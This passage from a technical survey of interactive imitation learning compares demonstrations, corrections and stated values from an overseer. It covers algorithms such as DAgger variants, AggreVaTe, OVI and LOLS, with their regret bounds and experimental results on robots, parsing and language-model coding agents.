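Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, noticed that this comparison counts whole trajectories, although an overseer need not correct a whole trajectory. Their algorithm STAGGER (state-wise DAgger) runs the current learner, picks one state at random from the run, asks the overseer for her action there, and updates the learner before the next run. At the end it picks one of the policies from the sequence at random. If the overseer is deterministic and belongs to a class of B policies, then after N corrections, with probability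 at least 1 − δ,

$$J(E)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\mu H\,\frac{\log B+2\log(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

If a correction costs C times as much as one step of a demonstration, N corrections cost as much as CN/H demonstrations. With that many demonstrations, the cloning bound is of order RH log B/(CN). STAGGER has the better guarantee when C is well below R/μ.

For a class of a million policies, 100 steps and one point per step, cloning needed 1,700 demonstrations, or 170,000 demonstrated steps, to guarantee a regret below one point with 95% confidence. With μ = 1, STAGGER needs about 2,000 corrections. Reading an unfamiliar draft up to page 12 to write one sentence is surely more work than writing the next sentence of one's own report, but here corrections would take less work in total even if each took 80 times as much as a demonstrated step. If one mistake can ruin the report, μ is as large as R and the advantage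 disappears.

Much of the gain comes from updating the learner after every correction. When the overseer corrects a whole run at once, the learner cannot use the first correction to decide where to go next, and Li and Zhang attribute an extra factor of H to that delay. However, their analysis does not count the learner's runs, and STAGGER starts a new one for each correction. Leaving them out is reasonable for text, but less so for an agent that spends an hour on each task.

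STAGGER was tested on four simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with 1,000 steps per run and trained neural networks as overseers. It matched or exceeded cloning with half as many labelled states. The gains were larger on the harder tasks and smaller for two of the robots, Ant and Hopper. For Walker, the results suggest that corrections could be worthwhile even if they cost three times as much as demonstrated steps. These factors of two and three are much smaller than the 80 in the example. The robots also have continuous actions, which the theorem does not cover.

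### Demonstrations first, then corrections

Corrections are inefficient at the start of training because a novice fails so early that the overseer spends her time on states no competent learner would reach. WARM-STAGGER, also by Li and Zhang, begins with demonstrations, discards every policy that contradicts them, and runs STAGGER on the rest. Its regret is within a constant of the smaller of STAGGER's bound, counting only the surviving policies, and the cloning bound, with a policy count that can be larger than the original when steps share a model.

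They also constructed a task in which combining demonstrations with corrections works far better than using either alone. The overseer walks along a cliff edge, where any wrong step is fatal. Occasionally she moves onto a safe slope, where a wrong step leads to a rest area that a walker can leave only by knowing the right action. She never takes that wrong step, so her demonstrations don't show the way out, and a learner that only imitates them gets stuck if it enters the rest area. A learner trained only on corrections keeps falling off the cliff before it has seen much of the edge. Demonstrations can teach the learner to walk the edge, and a few corrections can then teach it to leave the rest area.

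Li and Zhang simulated a version with 200 states on the edge, 1,000 on the slope and 100 steps per run. Cloning still did poorly after its demonstrations covered 80% of the slope. Starting WARM-STAGGER with 200 demonstrated steps wasn't enough, because the learner still had to explore the edge, but starting with 800 made it much more efficient than either pure method for the same total annotation effort.

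The division of the budget mattered less on the robots. When a correction counted the same against the budget as a demonstrated step, WARM-STAGGER performed about as well as STAGGER. When a correction counted double, a suitable mixture of the two performed better. The total budget was 400 labelled steps for two robots and 1,200 for the others, so the cloned learners saw at most slightly more than one full run, and in some cases less than half of one.

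### When corrections make the problem easier

The comparisons so far assume that both methods must learn the same policy. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which corrections let the learner avoid the difficult part. At the first step, the overseer chooses at random, following a pattern so complicated that learning it takes a number of demonstrations proportional to N, which can be arbitrarily large. At the second step, a simple action repairs any mistake made at the first. DAgger matches the overseer's performance after a number of episodes that does not depend on N.

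The analyst might, for instance, choose among thousands of report templates by a complicated private habit, even though any of them would work with the right introduction. A learner with only demonstrations has to reproduce her habit, because it has not seen how to proceed from the templates she avoids. With corrections, it can choose one of those templates and learn which introduction to add. Corrections help here because the overseer's behaviour is more complicated than good performance requires, regardless of how long the sequence is. Such complexity seems plausible for a human writer with many arbitrary preferences.

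Their other example concerns exploration. The overseer follows one of two policies, and her correction in a state she never visits would immediately reveal which. Demonstrations do not include that state, and DAgger does not reach it because its learner tries to go where the overseer goes. Both methods therefore have regret of order H/n. An algorithm that steers into the revealing state and asks for a correction there can identify the overseer's policy in a few episodes, even if the learner cannot recover from mistakes.

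For the analyst, this would mean receiving a draft that is bad as a report because it raises a rare contaminant only so that the learner can see how she would handle it. Foster and colleagues call both constructions somewhat contrived, and neither shows how often real tasks have this structure.

### Which states need a correction?

The original DAgger requires the overseer to give an action at every step, which is tedious for a person and may also produce bad answers. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out that people steer by watching how the car responds. When the learner has control, the car doesn't respond to the driver's steering at all. If control switches at random between her and the learner, the car seems to react late, and she may overcorrect.

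In the human-gated version of DAgger, the learner drives until the person judges that the car is in danger. She takes over, brings it back to safety without interruption, and returns control. Only her actions during these recoveries enter the training data. DAgger's guarantee does not directly apply, because the states in which she does not intervene have no labels.

The task was to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. All methods started from the same 10,000 demonstrated actions and added up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the human-gated learner improved faster and more steadily, while standard DAgger became unstable in later rounds as the learner took more control. In a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy had one collision and six road departures over 5,000 recorded samples. DAgger had one of each, and the human-gated policy had neither. Kelly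 and colleagues caution that this is too little driving for statistical significance. They also restrict the method to settings where the expert can quickly recognise danger and react. An analyst overseeing a draft would likewise have to notice that it had gone wrong before taking over.

The learner can also help decide when to ask for help. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks on the same data and used their disagreement as a measure of doubt. They set a threshold based on the doubt measured when the person intervened. In simulation, the final policy collided about 12 times as often when it started above that threshold as when it started below it. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) hands control to the expert when a state is novel or risky, and takes account of a budget for the expert's help. The two measures complement each other because an unfamiliar state may be harmless and a familiar one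 may be dangerous.

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule, with a guarantee, for when to request a correction. The algorithm tracks every model of the overseer that fits her past answers reasonably well. It requests a correction only when the gap between its top two actions is so small that one of these models could reverse their order. The paper allows the overseer to give different answers in the same state, and compares the learner with a policy that always takes her most probable action.

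Suppose that this action is always more probable than the next by a margin of at least ε, and that each step has its own class of B models. Up to constants and logarithms, the total regret over all episodes and the total number of corrections are at most

$$\text{regret}\;\lesssim\;\frac{H^2\log B}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad \text{corrections}\;\lesssim\;\frac{H^2\log B}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot\mathfrak{E}.$$

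Apart from logarithmic factors, neither bound grows with the number of episodes, so the share of states that need a correction falls towards zero. The factor 𝔈, the eluder dimension, is roughly the number of states, one after another, that the learner can still get wrong despite everything it has already learned. For linear models it is about the number of parameters, but for a general finite class it can be nearly as large as the number of models, which would make the second bound useless. Sekhari and colleagues proved that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. On Cartpole, a small pole-balancing task, their algorithm performed as well as methods that ask the expert at every step, with far fewer requests.

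The margin condition applies only to states that the overseer's most probable policy would visit. This is realistic, because a good driver may be sure what to do on an ordinary road but unsure in an emergency she would never have got into. Because the condition doesn't cover other states, the bound treats each departure from the overseer's path as if it could ruin the whole episode, so it includes no benefit from recoverability.

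Sekhari and colleagues also show that noise can make demonstrations nearly useless for this target. In their worst case, the number of demonstrations a learner needs from a noisy overseer grows like 2^H. If she chooses correctly 65% of the time at each of 30 steps, only about one demonstration in 400,000 is right throughout, so the later states of a flawless run almost never appear in the data. A learner that asks for corrections can work out the right first choice from repeated answers, take it every time, and then learn the next.

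### Corrections for language-model agents

When the overseer is another language model, labelling every step is practical, and an agent's turn is a natural unit to correct. Lauffer and colleagues measured how far weaker agents drift from expert ones and developed a training method based on what they found. In this method, called on-policy expert corrections, the weaker model starts work on a software bug and the expert takes over partway through. They then fine-tune the weaker model on runs that pass the task's tests, and conclude that effective training needs both ordinary demonstrations and data from the learner's own states.

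*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original algorithm. At each turn of a run, either the learner or a teacher model acts, and the teacher's share of the turns falls during training. At every turn, the learner trains on the action the teacher would take, whichever model acts. The learners were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model specialised in code. The learners trained on 2,338 real software tasks. The table gives the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, of which 466 were usable.

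| Training method | 4B learner | 8B learner |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on final test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Learner starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger with mixed turns | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Most of the improvement came from demonstrations. Part of that gain came from learning to submit a solution at all, which the untrained 4B model did in about half of its attempts and the fine-tuned one in 97.6%. Corrections added another 4.4 points for the smaller learner and 6.4 for the larger, or about 20 and 30 more bugs fixed. With 466 tasks, each percentage has a standard error of roughly two points, so the ranking of the closest methods is uncertain. The comparison with reinforcement learning is the weakest in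 the table because those runs used only 293 tasks.

Other measurements fit DAgger's explanation. Li and colleagues had the 4B learner attempt 100 tasks alone and measured how far its token probabilities were from the teacher's in the states it reached. During fine-tuning on demonstrations, this divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With mixed turns, it stayed near 0.10. On-policy distillation, where the learner acts alone, was slow to start because early runs went wrong before reaching anything useful. After about 3,000 training samples, it solved 13% of a 100-task subset, compared with 20% for the DAgger version. WARM-STAGGER addresses the same cold-start problem with demonstrations, while the DAgger version addresses it by having the teacher take some of the turns.

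These corrections cover the learner's own states only at the start of each turn. Within a turn, the learner trains on the teacher's text word by word, as in ordinary cloning, so it still gets no examples of how to continue a sentence or command that it has begun badly.

A corrected turn also omits the reason for the correction. If the learner refunds a customer too early and the expert's correction asks for the order number first, the learner has to infer which rule it broke. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) therefore has the expert model review every turn of the learner's runs. For each wrong turn, the expert writes a corrected action and a critique that identifies the policy, missing information or tool restriction the learner overlooked.

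## When must the overseer say how much each choice matters?

A correction omits both how much a mistake matters and the reason for it. A learner that can eventually agree with the overseer everywhere doesn't need to know how much each mistake matters, because it will end up making none. But a learner with limited capacity will still make some mistakes, and it can't use corrections alone to limit them to the ones that matter least.

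Suppose the learner's reports on drinking water contain two kinds of error. It misplaces a comma in 5% of reports, which loses 1 point out of 100, and misstates the lead level in 1%, which loses 50. The average loss is 0.05 × 1 + 0.01 × 50 = 0.55 points per report. The learner can fix only one kind of error. Training that counts disagreements with the analyst will fix the commas, because those errors are five times as common. That leaves a loss of 0.5 points per report, while fixing the lead levels would leave 0.05.

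DAgger's guarantee gives a worse bound for the better of these two learners, the one that still misplaces commas. The bound is the expected number of disagreements multiplied by μ, the harm from the worst single mistake, which is 50 here. That gives 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 for this learner and 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 for the one that still misstates lead levels.

Some mistakes make the rest of the task easier to imitate. Ross and Bagnell give the example of a learner that drives straight off a cliff. From then on, the expert would only hold the wheel straight, which is easy to copy. Over 100 steps, this learner disagrees with the expert once, while a learner that stays on the road but takes five bends differently disagrees five times.

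### Finishing the sequence to see what a choice was worth

Cost-sensitive feedback attaches a cost or a value to each available action. It is easy to produce when a program can check the finished sequence against an answer key. *Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) uses this fact in SEARN, an algorithm for tasks such as labelling every word in a sentence with its part of speech. The overseer is a program that reads the answer key and picks the best next label, given the labels so far. It also serves as the first policy. Each round has five steps.

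1. The current policy labels every training sentence.
2. At each word, SEARN tries every possible label, and the current policy finishes the sentence each time.
3. The cost of a label is the loss of the resulting sentence minus the loss that the best label would have led to.
4. An ordinary learning algorithm trains a classifier to choose labels with low costs.
5. The new policy uses this classifier with probability β at each word and the old policy otherwise.

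After enough rounds the policy almost never consults the answer key, and SEARN removes that part, since new sentences come without a key.

Each round can make the policy slightly worse, so the guarantee depends on limiting the damage. In a sequence of H choices, the new classifier makes exactly one of them with a probability of about Hβ. This adds an average loss of ℓ, the classifier's average cost per choice. The classifier makes two or more of the choices with a probability of at most H²β²/2, and the loss could then be as high as R, the most that a sequence can lose. With β = 1/H³ and 2H³ ln H rounds, these losses add up to

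$$J(E)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;2H\ln H\cdot\bar\ell\;+\;\frac{1+\ln H}{H}\,R ,$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average of ℓ over the rounds. For 100 choices, β would be one in a million and training would take about 9.2 million rounds. Daumé and colleagues consider these settings pessimistic, because a new classifier usually agrees with the old policy, and in practice they choose β on held-out data.

SEARN's costs depend on how the current policy would finish the sentence. A common shortcut assumes that the overseer finishes it, which is often much faster to compute and works about as well on easy problems. Ross and Bagnell's algorithm AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate) always uses the overseer's values, and their analysis justifies the shortcut theoretically.

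With the analyst as overseer, AggreVaTe has the learner write a report up to a randomly chosen point. The algorithm tries one candidate for the next sentence, and the analyst writes the rest. The score of the finished report is an estimate of that sentence's value. (In the first round, the analyst writes the opening too.) The learner then trains on the estimates from all rounds to choose sentences with high values, and the trainer keeps the best version, as in DAgger. If the training method has no regret and each round supplies unlimited data, then after N rounds

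$$J(E)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;H\,(\varepsilon_{\text{class}}+\gamma_N)+\text{(a term that vanishes as } N \text{ grows)}.$$

As in DAgger's guarantee, γ_N is the vanishing average regret. The remaining term, ε_class, is the value per step that the best single policy in the learner's class loses in the states from all rounds, compared with always taking the action to which the overseer assigns the highest value. The bound therefore weights each mistake by how much value it loses. If commas and lead levels are the only sources of error, Hε_class is 0.05, because the best policy leaves the comma errors uncorrected.

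Values take more work to collect than corrections. From a run of 100 steps, DAgger collects 100 corrections, while AggreVaTe collects one value, and the overseer has to complete about half of the run on average to provide it. Limited data adds to the difficulty. When AggreVaTe tries actions chosen uniformly at random and learns their values by regression, its bound includes a factor of √A for A possible actions, or about 316 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger until the learner is reasonably good and using values only to refine it.

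An overseer could also state a value without finishing the sequence. The thesis *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) models such an expert as a function that returns a value for any state and action, and notes that each answer requires either simulator time or human labelling. The analyst might say that a report with this opening will probably end up at 70. Ross and Bagnell expect even a crude estimate to help, such as the knowledge that driving off a cliff is very bad. However it is obtained, the value assumes that the overseer takes over afterwards, so it can still lead a weak learner to choose the narrow cliff road that only the expert can drive.

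### Learning from values instead of trial and error

AggreVaTe retrains on all its data in every round, which becomes slow for a large neural network. Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017), in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, replaced the retraining with a gradient step. In rewards, the learner's weights θ move in the direction

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s_h\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{a}\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s_h)\,A^{E}(s_h,a)\Big],$$

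where A^E(s, a) is the advantage of action a if the overseer acts from then on. The step makes actions with a high advantage more likely in the states the learner has just reached, and the algorithm can then discard the data. The no-regret guarantee doesn't carry over to neural networks, because it requires a loss that is convex in the weights.

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning has the same form, except that the learner finishes the sequence. Early in training, the learner usually finishes badly whatever it chose first, so a good first choice looks hardly better than a poor one. The overseer's values show the difference even then.

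Sun and colleagues calculated how much an overseer's values can reduce regret on a tree of choices. The learner goes left or right at each node and receives a random reward at the end of its path. For a tree with S nodes and N attempts, the total regret of any reinforcement learning method is at least of order √(SN) in the worst case, because the method has to sample the different endings. With an optimal overseer's exact values, total regret can be of order ln S, which is about 14 for a million nodes, because comparing the two values at the root rules out half the tree. If the values are noisy, regret grows with √N but still depends on S only through logarithms.

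For general tasks with S states, their bound is better than that of a near-optimal reinforcement learning method by a factor of roughly √(HAS). These comparisons count attempts but not the overseer's work in supplying the values.

In simulated control tasks, the learner outperformed its expert by 25% on CartPole, by 5.8% on Acrobot (swinging a two-part arm upright) and by 5.4% on a walking robot. It reached 97% of the expert's performance on a hopping robot. Reinforcement learning made no progress in 6 of 10 Acrobot trials because an untrained policy almost never earned a reward there. When given only the positions of the arm's parts, the learner still reached 92% of the performance of an expert given the full state.

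Sun and colleagues also trained models to parse handwritten algebra, which means working out how the symbols in an equation depend on one another. They had only 400 sets of equations, and the overseer was a program with access to the correct parse. The table shows the share of symbols each model attached correctly.

| Training method | Model | Correct attachments |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's values on the learner's states | Recurrent network | 92.4% |
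| Overseer's values on the learner's states | Simple network | 85.1% |
| DAgger | Kernel classifier | 83.2% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | Recurrent network | 82.6% |
| Supervised learning on the overseer's states | Recurrent network | 81.3% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Recurrent network | 25.6% |

Values clearly beat trial and error on this small data set. It is harder to tell how much they add to corrections, because the DAgger figure comes from earlier work with another kind of model, and the supervised recurrent network was trained with neither the values nor the learner's own states.

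### A task that stated values make easy

The original guarantees showed that AggreVaTe is no worse than DAgger but did not identify a task where it is better. The researchers who proved the horizon-free bound for behaviour cloning later constructed such a task.

This example builds on the template example, in which a learner used corrections to rescue reports on templates that the analyst avoids. Here the analyst always picks at random from a particular half of N templates. A report on one of her templates gets full marks whatever comes next. A report on any other template gets full marks only if its introduction comes from a particular half of N possible introductions. Given such a report, she picks an introduction at random from that half. The learner doesn't know which templates or introductions are in these halves.

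As before, her demonstrations don't show how to rescue a template she avoids. Adding values to the demonstrations doesn't help, because she could rescue a report on any template, so all N templates have the same value under her policy. A learner with only this data has to work out which templates she uses, which takes a number of demonstrations proportional to N.

Corrections on the learner's drafts cover the avoided templates, but each one reveals only one suitable introduction, so finding the whole suitable half again takes a number of corrections proportional to N. Values on the learner's drafts show the score of every introduction at once. After a single draft with an avoided template, the learner knows all the suitable introductions and can use any template. A learner that picks templates at random picks an avoided one half the time, so the chance that ten drafts include none is 1 in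 1,024.

The result applies only to learners that must end up with a policy of the analyst's own form, choosing at random from half of the options. Without this restriction the task is trivial, because a learner could get full marks every time by copying one template from one demonstration. The researchers expect a more complicated construction to remove the restriction. The example shows that values can greatly reduce the learner's work when it must otherwise reproduce a complicated pattern of choices, but it doesn't show that simpler ways to succeed are rare.

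### Inferring values from corrections

In July 2026, Viano and colleagues showed that a learner can sometimes benefit from the overseer's values even if the overseer never states them. Their algorithm, OVI, uses only corrections on the learner's own states as feedback, but it also needs a class 𝒬 of candidate value functions that includes the overseer's true one.

The method starts from the performance difference lemma, which expresses regret as the value that the learner loses in its own states. OVI can't calculate this loss directly, because it doesn't know which candidate is the true one. But the true loss can be no larger than the worst loss under any candidate, so

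$$J(E)-J(\pi)\;\le\;\sum_{h=1}^{H}\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_{s_h\sim\pi}\Big[Q_h(s_h,E)-Q_h(s_h,\pi)\Big].$$

Corrections are enough to estimate the right-hand side, since the overseer only has to supply her choice of action. A policy that makes the right-hand side small will do well whichever candidate is true.

For example, suppose the analyst presents figures in either a table or a chart, depending on an arbitrary habit. One candidate value function gives 1 point to a table or a chart and 0 to a plain list. Another gives 1 point to all three. A learner that tosses a coin to choose between a table and a chart disagrees with her half the time, but it loses nothing under either candidate, so OVI does not push it to change. A learner that writes a list loses a point under one candidate, so OVI will steer it away from lists. DAgger would keep training the learner to match when she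 uses charts.

OVI learns the policy one step at a time. At step h, the learner acts with the policy already learned for the earlier steps, and the overseer gives her choice in the states it reaches. The algorithm then repeatedly finds the candidate under which the learner loses most and raises the probability of the actions that this candidate rates highly. The policy for step h is the average over these repetitions. Learning the steps in order keeps the states at step h fixed while its policy changes, because those states depend only on earlier choices.

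To bring regret below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, OVI needs a number of corrections of order

$$\frac{H^5R^4\,\log A\,\log(|\mathcal{Q}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4},$$

up to further logarithms. The size of a policy class does not appear, so arbitrary habits cost nothing if they don't affect values. The rest of the bound is too large to serve as a budget. With 100 steps and a target of 1% of R, the factor H⁵R⁴/ε⁴ alone is 10¹⁸. A variant that reuses its corrections reduces this factor to H³R²/ε², or 10¹⁰, but the learner still needs about as many runs as before.

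The saving also depends on having few candidate value functions. In the template task, any half of the introductions could be the suitable half, and each possible half gives a different value function. There are close to 2^N candidates, so log |𝒬| is of order N. The bound in OVI's guarantee therefore grows with N, while a learner that is given the values directly needs only a few drafts.

The experiments used far fewer corrections than the theorem requires. In four small control tasks, the expert was a neural network with two layers of 64 units, and the learners also had two layers, with 2 to 64 units in each. OVI and DAgger each had 10 rounds of corrections, and the methods without interaction had 10 demonstrations. Behaviour cloning and DAgger did well when the learner was as large as the expert and got worse as the learner shrank, but OVI performed well even with two units per layer. These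 runs used one policy for all steps, a simplification that the theorem doesn't cover.

Viano and colleagues also compared OVI with DAgger on an artificial task with exponentially many optimal policies. OVI's regret fell faster. DAgger's trajectories gradually came to resemble the expert's, but OVI learned to score as well as the expert while its trajectories stayed as different from the expert's as they had been at the start.

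### Why demonstrations cannot replace the interaction

Combining a small set of candidate values with demonstrations does not, in general, spare the overseer from reading the learner's drafts. Viano and colleagues proved this by constructing two-step tasks with on the order of X states and only two candidate value functions, in which any method that learns from demonstrations alone needs on the order of X/ε demonstrations.

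The difficulty comes from actions that are equally good. A learner guided by values has no reason to prefer one of them, even if the overseer always takes the same one, so it may enter a state that her demonstrations never cover and where the two candidates differ on what to do next. In a three-state example, a broad family of value-based methods keeps a regret of at least 0.25 however many demonstrations it receives. One correction in the missing state would identify the right candidate. Demonstrations can suffice when the overseer's own work already covers the states the learner might reach, but Viano and colleagues do not consider this condition easy to meet.

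Knowing the rewards is not enough either. In some two-step tasks, a learner that knows exactly what every action earns in every state, and can ask for corrections, still needs on the order of X/ε rounds. It knows which states are worth reaching but has to discover which actions lead there. Values contain this information because they include the rewards that come after an action.

Language models don't face that problem, because the effect of writing a token is known in advance, but they do face a computational one. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, which studied learners that know only a set of possible grading rules, treats a whole response as a single action. Applying its method to a long chain of reasoning would require searching for the response that the estimated grading rule ranks highest. With 100,000 possible tokens at each of 1,000 positions, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible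 responses. OVI would replace that search with 1,000 successive choices, each among 100,000 tokens.

In return, the learner must represent the value of every unfinished response, as a process reward model does, and the overseer must be available to correct the learner's drafts. As designed, OVI also stores a separate policy for each position, which is impractical for long texts. Viano and colleagues leave open whether the approach works for real language models.

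### What the overseer has to state

OVI looks for a policy that does well under every candidate, without learning how much each mistake matters. Sometimes no such policy is available to the learner. Suppose there are two candidates for grading the water reports. One deducts 1 point for a misplaced comma and 50 for a wrong lead level, and the other reverses these deductions. The analyst corrects both errors under either candidate, so her corrections can't reveal which one is true, no matter how many she makes.

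A learner needs to know how much each choice matters if it can avoid only one of the two errors, but not if it can avoid both. Preparing for the worst case instead would lead it to the wrong choice. If it keeps the lead errors, it loses at most 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 points under either candidate. If it keeps the comma errors, it could lose 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points. So it would fix the comma errors, just as it would if it counted disagreements.

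The analyst can prevent this by saying that a wrong lead level is more than five times as bad as a misplaced comma, since comma errors are five times as common. She doesn't need to finish any drafts or estimate any scores precisely.

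## Can the learner become better than its overseer?

The guarantees so far compare the learner with its overseer, so a learner can meet them without surpassing a poor overseer. Stated values make a little improvement possible, because a learner can choose better than the overseer by always taking the action with the highest value, as Sun and colleagues' learner did on CartPole. But the analyst's values are based on her finishing the report herself, so they are too low for an opening that only a better writer could turn into a good report.

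### Who writes the opening and who finishes

Chang and colleagues designed LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search) for overseers who may perform poorly. Like SEARN and AggreVaTe, LOLS scores an action by finishing the sequence after it. These methods need a roll-in policy, which generates the sequence up to the point where the algorithm tries different actions, and a roll-out policy, which generates the rest.

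| Roll-in | Overseer finishes | Overseer or learner finishes, at random | Learner finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Can leave a large regret | Can leave a large regret | Can leave a large regret |
| Learner | Can end far from a local optimum | LOLS | Ordinary reinforcement learning |

With overseer roll-ins, the learner gets no examples from states that only its own choices reach. Chang and colleagues show this with a small graph of two successive choices. The first choice is between a and b, and the second is between c and d after a, or e and f after b. The overseer takes a and then c, but she would take f after b. Both a–c and b–f get full marks. If she writes the openings and the endings, the algorithm collects examples at the first choice and after a, but never after b. Since she would follow b with f, a and b score equally well. The learner can therefore settle on b without any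 loss on its training examples, and it then has to guess between e and f. Letting the learner write some of the endings doesn't help if it can't tell a from b, because it will still reach the state after b half the time without having trained there.

Overseer roll-outs cause a different problem, but only when the overseer is not optimal. Another graph has the same structure as this example, where the writer chooses the data first and then the format.

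| | Prose | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly averages | 60 | 61 |
| Individual readings | 59 | 100 |

The analyst uses averages and always writes prose, so she scores 60. When the algorithm tries each kind of data and lets her finish the report, averages score 60 and readings score 59, so the learner picks averages. The second choice is the last, so the analyst has nothing left to finish, and the learner finds that a map adds a point. It scores 61, one point more than the analyst, with no loss on any training example. Yet it would score 100 if it changed only its first decision, provided it also draws a map when it has the readings.

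If the learner finishes half of the roll-outs, the mean score is 0.5 × 59 + 0.5 × 100 = 79.5 for readings and 60.5 for averages, so the learner switches to readings. The learner could also finish all of the roll-outs, but then the overseer would have no role and the problem would become reinforcement learning, which is much harder over long sequences.

### What LOLS guarantees

In each round, the learner writes up to each decision point and the algorithm tries every available action there. The overseer finishes the sequence with probability β, and otherwise the learner does. A no-regret method then updates the learner on the resulting scores. The final policy, π̄, is a random pick from all the rounds, and it satisfies

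$$\beta\,\big[J(E)-J(\bar\pi)\big]+(1-\beta)\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big[\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_{s_h\sim\bar\pi}\,Q^{\bar\pi}_h(s_h,\pi)-J(\bar\pi)\Big]\;\le\;H\,\delta_N .$$

The first bracket is the regret against the overseer. Each term of the sum measures how much the learner could gain by choosing differently at one step and then continuing as before. On the right, δ_N is the average loss per decision that remains after N rounds of training.

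Suppose β is 0.5 and the right-hand side is 2 points. The sum of the available single-step gains is never negative, so the learner scores at most 4 points less than the overseer. If the two score the same, the sum is at most 4 points. If the learner is 30 points ahead, the first part of the formula is −15, and the bound allows a sum of up to 34 points. LOLS can therefore stop well short of a local optimum, but only if it scores far above the overseer.

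More training reduces δ_N, but only to a minimum that may be above zero, even if the learner can represent every policy. This is because LOLS has to use the same action whichever policy completes the sequence, while the bound compares that action with the best action for each of those policies separately.

A local optimum can be worse than the best policy, as with the report written entirely for lay readers, and reaching one can take exponentially many updates. To prove this, Chang and colleagues consider policies that make a fixed choice of 0 or 1 at each step, so that changing one decision flips one bit. With three steps, suppose the scores rise along the path 000 → 001 → 011 → 111 → 110, and all other policies get the lowest score. Only two flips separate 000 from 110, but the policies in between, 100 and 010, both have the lowest score. An algorithm that changes one decision at a time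 therefore has to make all four flips along the path, even if it knows the exact score of every neighbouring policy. With H steps, the length of the longest such path grows in proportion to 2^H.

### Good, poor and random overseers

Chang and colleagues tested all six combinations on dependency parsing, which means identifying the word that each word in a sentence depends on. The optimal overseer always led to the best parse still reachable. The suboptimal one made the right choice when it was obvious and an arbitrary one otherwise, and the bad one always chose arbitrarily. The table gives the percentage of words attached correctly.

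| Overseer | Roll-in | Overseer finishes | Either finishes | Learner finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Overseer | 87.2 | 89.7 | 88.2 |
| Optimal | Learner | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | Overseer | 83.3 | 87.2 | 81.6 |
| Suboptimal | Learner | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Bad | Overseer | 68.7 | 65.4 | 66.7 |
| Bad | Learner | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

When a bad overseer replaced an optimal one, LOLS lost only 1.1 points, while SEARN fell from 84.0% to 63.4%. On a second task, sorting network connections into five classes, the choice of roll-in mattered most. With learner roll-ins, the average cost was 0.266 or 0.267, whichever policy did the roll-out and however bad the overseer was. With overseer roll-ins, it was about 0.28 for an optimal overseer and as high as 1.67 for a bad one.

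Mixing overseer and learner roll-outs lowers accuracy when the overseer is already optimal. In part-of-speech tagging, where copying the correct label is always the best choice, learner roll-ins gave 95.6% accuracy when the overseer finished the sequence but 94.1% when either the overseer or the learner could finish it.

In all three tasks, the algorithm scored finished sequences against correct answers, so the grading was perfect even when the bad overseer knew nothing about how to finish a parse. LOLS also tried every action at every point, which requires many scores for the same sentence. A website's owner, by contrast, gets only one reaction from each visitor, to one version of the page. For this setting, Chang and colleagues give a variant that usually follows the learned policy and occasionally tries one random action at one random point. If the policy class contains good enough choices,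 the variant's regret per visit is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of visits, so halving the regret takes about eight times as many visits.

### The same idea in neural networks

*SEARNN* (Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues, 2017) adapted LOLS to recurrent neural networks, a common type of sequence model before transformers. At each position, the algorithm tries every token a, finishes the sequence and measures the resulting error c(a). It then trains the network towards probabilities proportional to exp(−αc(a)), where α controls how strongly the best token dominates. Maximum likelihood treats a nearly right token and an absurd one as equally wrong.

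On handwritten words, training with learner roll-ins and mixed roll-outs reduced the share of wrong letters from 2.8% under maximum likelihood to 1.0%. In a spelling task where 30% of the characters were random replacements, it reduced the error from 19.3% to 17.7%. The method needs one roll-out for each possible token at each position. A 15-letter word with 26 possible letters therefore needs 390 roll-outs, and a 1,000-token response with a vocabulary of 100,000 would need 100 million. Trying only five letters per position kept most or all of the improvement and ran about five times as fast.

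German-to-English translation did not follow the grid. SEARNN raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 24.8 to 26.8, but only with overseer roll-ins. Learner roll-ins performed poorly. One explanation Leblond and colleagues offer is that their overseer, a heuristic based on the correct translation, gave little useful signal after a poor opening. Learner roll-ins work only if the policy that completes the learner's drafts can provide a useful signal from them.

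### Several overseers, each good at something

A learner can outperform two mediocre overseers by imitating each one where that overseer is stronger. Suppose a chemist and an economist each write a water report with one chapter on contaminants and one on costs. The chemist earns 5 points for the contaminants chapter and 2 for the costs chapter, and the economist earns 2 and 5. Each scores 7 in total, but a learner that imitates the chemist on contaminants and the economist on costs scores 10.

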